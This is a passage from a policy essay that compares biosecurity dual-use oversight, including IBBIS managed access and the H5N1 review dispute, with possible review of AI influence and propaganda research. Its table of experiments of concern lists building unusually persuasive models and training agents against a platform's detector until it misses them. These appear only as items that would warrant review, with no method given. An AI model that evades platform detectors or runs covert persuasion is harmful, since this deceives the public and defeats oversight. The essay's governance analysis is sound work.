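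The team spent ten months working confidentially with screening companies and biosecurity organisations to develop patches, and published in Science only after the companies had widely adopted them. Computer security researchers call this practice coordinated disclosure. But the data and code could still help someone look for new ways past the screening, so the team withheld the riskier parts.

A nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), holds them. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how access works:

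1. A researcher applies to IBBIS, giving their identity, their affiliation and what they intend to do with the material.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts judges whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research.
3. An approved applicant signs an agreement, including a promise of confidentiality, suited to the material requested.
4. IBBIS releases the material, which it has sorted into tiers from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software.

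Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system indefinitely. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk falls, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. As far as Microsoft knows, no leading scientific journal had formally endorsed such an arrangement before.

This design has advantages for influence research. Applicants deal with a separate organisation instead of the authors, although the separation is incomplete because Tessa Alexanian, one of the paper's authors, worked at IBBIS. Declassification would be especially useful, because a prompt that makes today's models unusually persuasive may add nothing once ordinary models write as persuasively without it. Whoever holds the files could reconsider each one every year.

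Deciding which users are legitimate would be harder. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes criteria for judging users of risky biological software and ways to verify them. A biologist can usually point to a laboratory and a record of related work, but a freelance journalist studying propaganda may have neither.

### An illustrative list for influence research

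No official body has drawn up a list of experiments of concern for influence research. The list below is only an illustration, made by looking for a counterpart to each item in the Fink report.

| In biology | Possible counterpart in influence research |
|---|---|
| Make a vaccine ineffective | Find messages that still persuade people who have been warned about them |
| Resist useful drugs | Find falsehoods that people go on believing after a correction |
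| Increase virulence | Build a model much more persuasive than existing ones on real political subjects |
| Increase transmission | Find out what makes real users pass on a campaign's messages |
| Change the host range | Make a working campaign cheap to adapt to new languages or communities |
| Evade detection | Train agents against a platform's detector until it misses them |
| Turn an agent into a weapon | Connect a tested campaign to live accounts |

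Reviewers would examine an experiment on the list more closely but would not automatically refuse it. Hackenburg and colleagues' work on a model that picks the most persuasive reply would probably qualify for this closer review, as would Cuevas and colleagues' method for adapting disinformation to different places. Reviewers might well have approved both and asked only who would receive the model or the code. The USC simulation of 50 agents would probably not qualify, because its agents neither tried to beat a real detector nor addressed real people.

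The entry on detection could easily obstruct defenders, who have to attack their own detectors to improve them. A sensible rule would exempt a team that works with the platform and keeps the resulting agents private. The entry on corrections has a similar problem. To improve a debriefing, researchers need to know which falsehoods people still believe after it.

Reviewers would also need to decide how likely a dangerous result must be to count. The 2024 biosecurity policy covered outcomes that relevant experts would expect with "a non-trivial likelihood", and left out those that were possible but highly unlikely. This standard works when experts can predict results reasonably well. But in persuasion research, simulations have failed to predict the effects of real interventions, and human experts may not do much better.

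The No Blue Sky principle may be more useful than the list. Applied to influence research, it would stop a team from inventing a tactic that no adversary was likely to try. This seems to conflict with Schroeder and colleagues, who want detectors to anticipate tactics that nobody has used yet. But the 2017 version of the principle required only that a pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic, not that it already exist or even be able to evolve. Researchers could likewise justify work on an unused tactic by showing that adversaries already had the tools for it and a reason to use it.

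### Where the analogy fails

A virus that escapes from a laboratory can infect people who have never heard of the experiment, who can then infect others. Propaganda also spreads from person to person, but people can ignore it, argue with it or change their minds again. Costello and colleagues' corrective chatbot brought belief in conspiracy theories below its starting level, at least for a while, whereas debriefing can't cure an infection. A simulated campaign also can't escape on its own unless its agents can reach real accounts. The worst plausible accident is therefore much smaller than a pandemic, and a review as heavy as the one for dangerous pathogens would be hard to justify.

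Some harm from propaganda is permanent, however. A country cannot easily rerun an election after learning that a false story decided it, and someone may act violently on a rumour before anyone corrects it. The harm is also diffuse, which makes risks and benefits difficult to compare. Reviewers of a flu experiment can at least try to estimate deaths, but reviewers of propaganda research have no agreed way to weigh a small loss of trust among millions of people against a better detector.

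The 2012 policy was easy to apply because researchers could check whether their pathogen was among the 15 listed. Influence research has no similar list, and a story about vaccines may be harmless in one country and lead to deaths in another. This objection is less serious than it first appears, because supporters of review can reply that biology has itself moved from lists, which miss whatever is new, to judging risk. But the complaints about the July 2026 policy show that judging risk can leave researchers unsure what is covered. If microbiologists can't tell this about work on a physical organism, computer scientists will find it harder to tell whether a chatbot experiment could cause "significant negative societal consequences".

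Legal protection for speech is a bigger obstacle. An experiment with a virus involves physical acts that a government can regulate, even if it can't easily stop scientists from discussing them. An influence experiment consists mostly of writing and publishing messages, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects most political speech, including much that is false. The government can set conditions on its own grants, but it would struggle to forbid a privately funded team to run a simulation or describe the results. Epstein warns that even a binding rule on enhanced pathogens might be too subjective to satisfy constitutional due process, which requires that researchers be able to understand what is prohibited.

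European law gives governments more room to restrict publication. The Dutch government treated Fouchier's manuscript as an export that needed a licence. He at first planned to publish without one, according to an April 2012 headline listed in CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*, but he later applied for and received one. The licence added little delay, but the precedent worried scientists who had never thought of a paper as an export.

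The reviewer's own interests may be the hardest problem. They became an issue in the bird flu case even though nobody in the dispute wanted a pandemic. NIH had funded the research under review, and Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, complained about how it had handled the second review. CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* reported that the agency denied the accusation and said it had sought the most scientifically rigorous review possible. Osterholm directs CIDRAP, so its reports are not a disinterested source either, but the dispute shows why a funder should not organise the review of its own projects.

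A government may want the dangerous result of propaganda research, and could favour work that improves its own campaigns. The July 2026 policy lets agencies request a review within 30 days, instead of the usual target of 90, if the work responds to a declared public health or agricultural emergency or is "critical to national security". A faster review is reasonable for an urgently needed vaccine. If applied to influence research, the national security provision would give an intelligence agency priority over its critics. Federal agencies also set up the policy's "independent" review body, and its members include officials.

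Supporters of review can answer that the government need not run it. The Fink report left the review of papers to journals, and IBBIS is a nonprofit. A similar organisation for influence research could take money from several countries and foundations and publish its reasons for each refusal, so that outsiders could check whether it treated different political causes equally. It would have no legal power over a team that ignored it, but American biosecurity policy has also relied mainly on funding conditions. A private foundation could require its grant holders to submit risky experiments for review before they start and deposit their most dangerous files afterwards.
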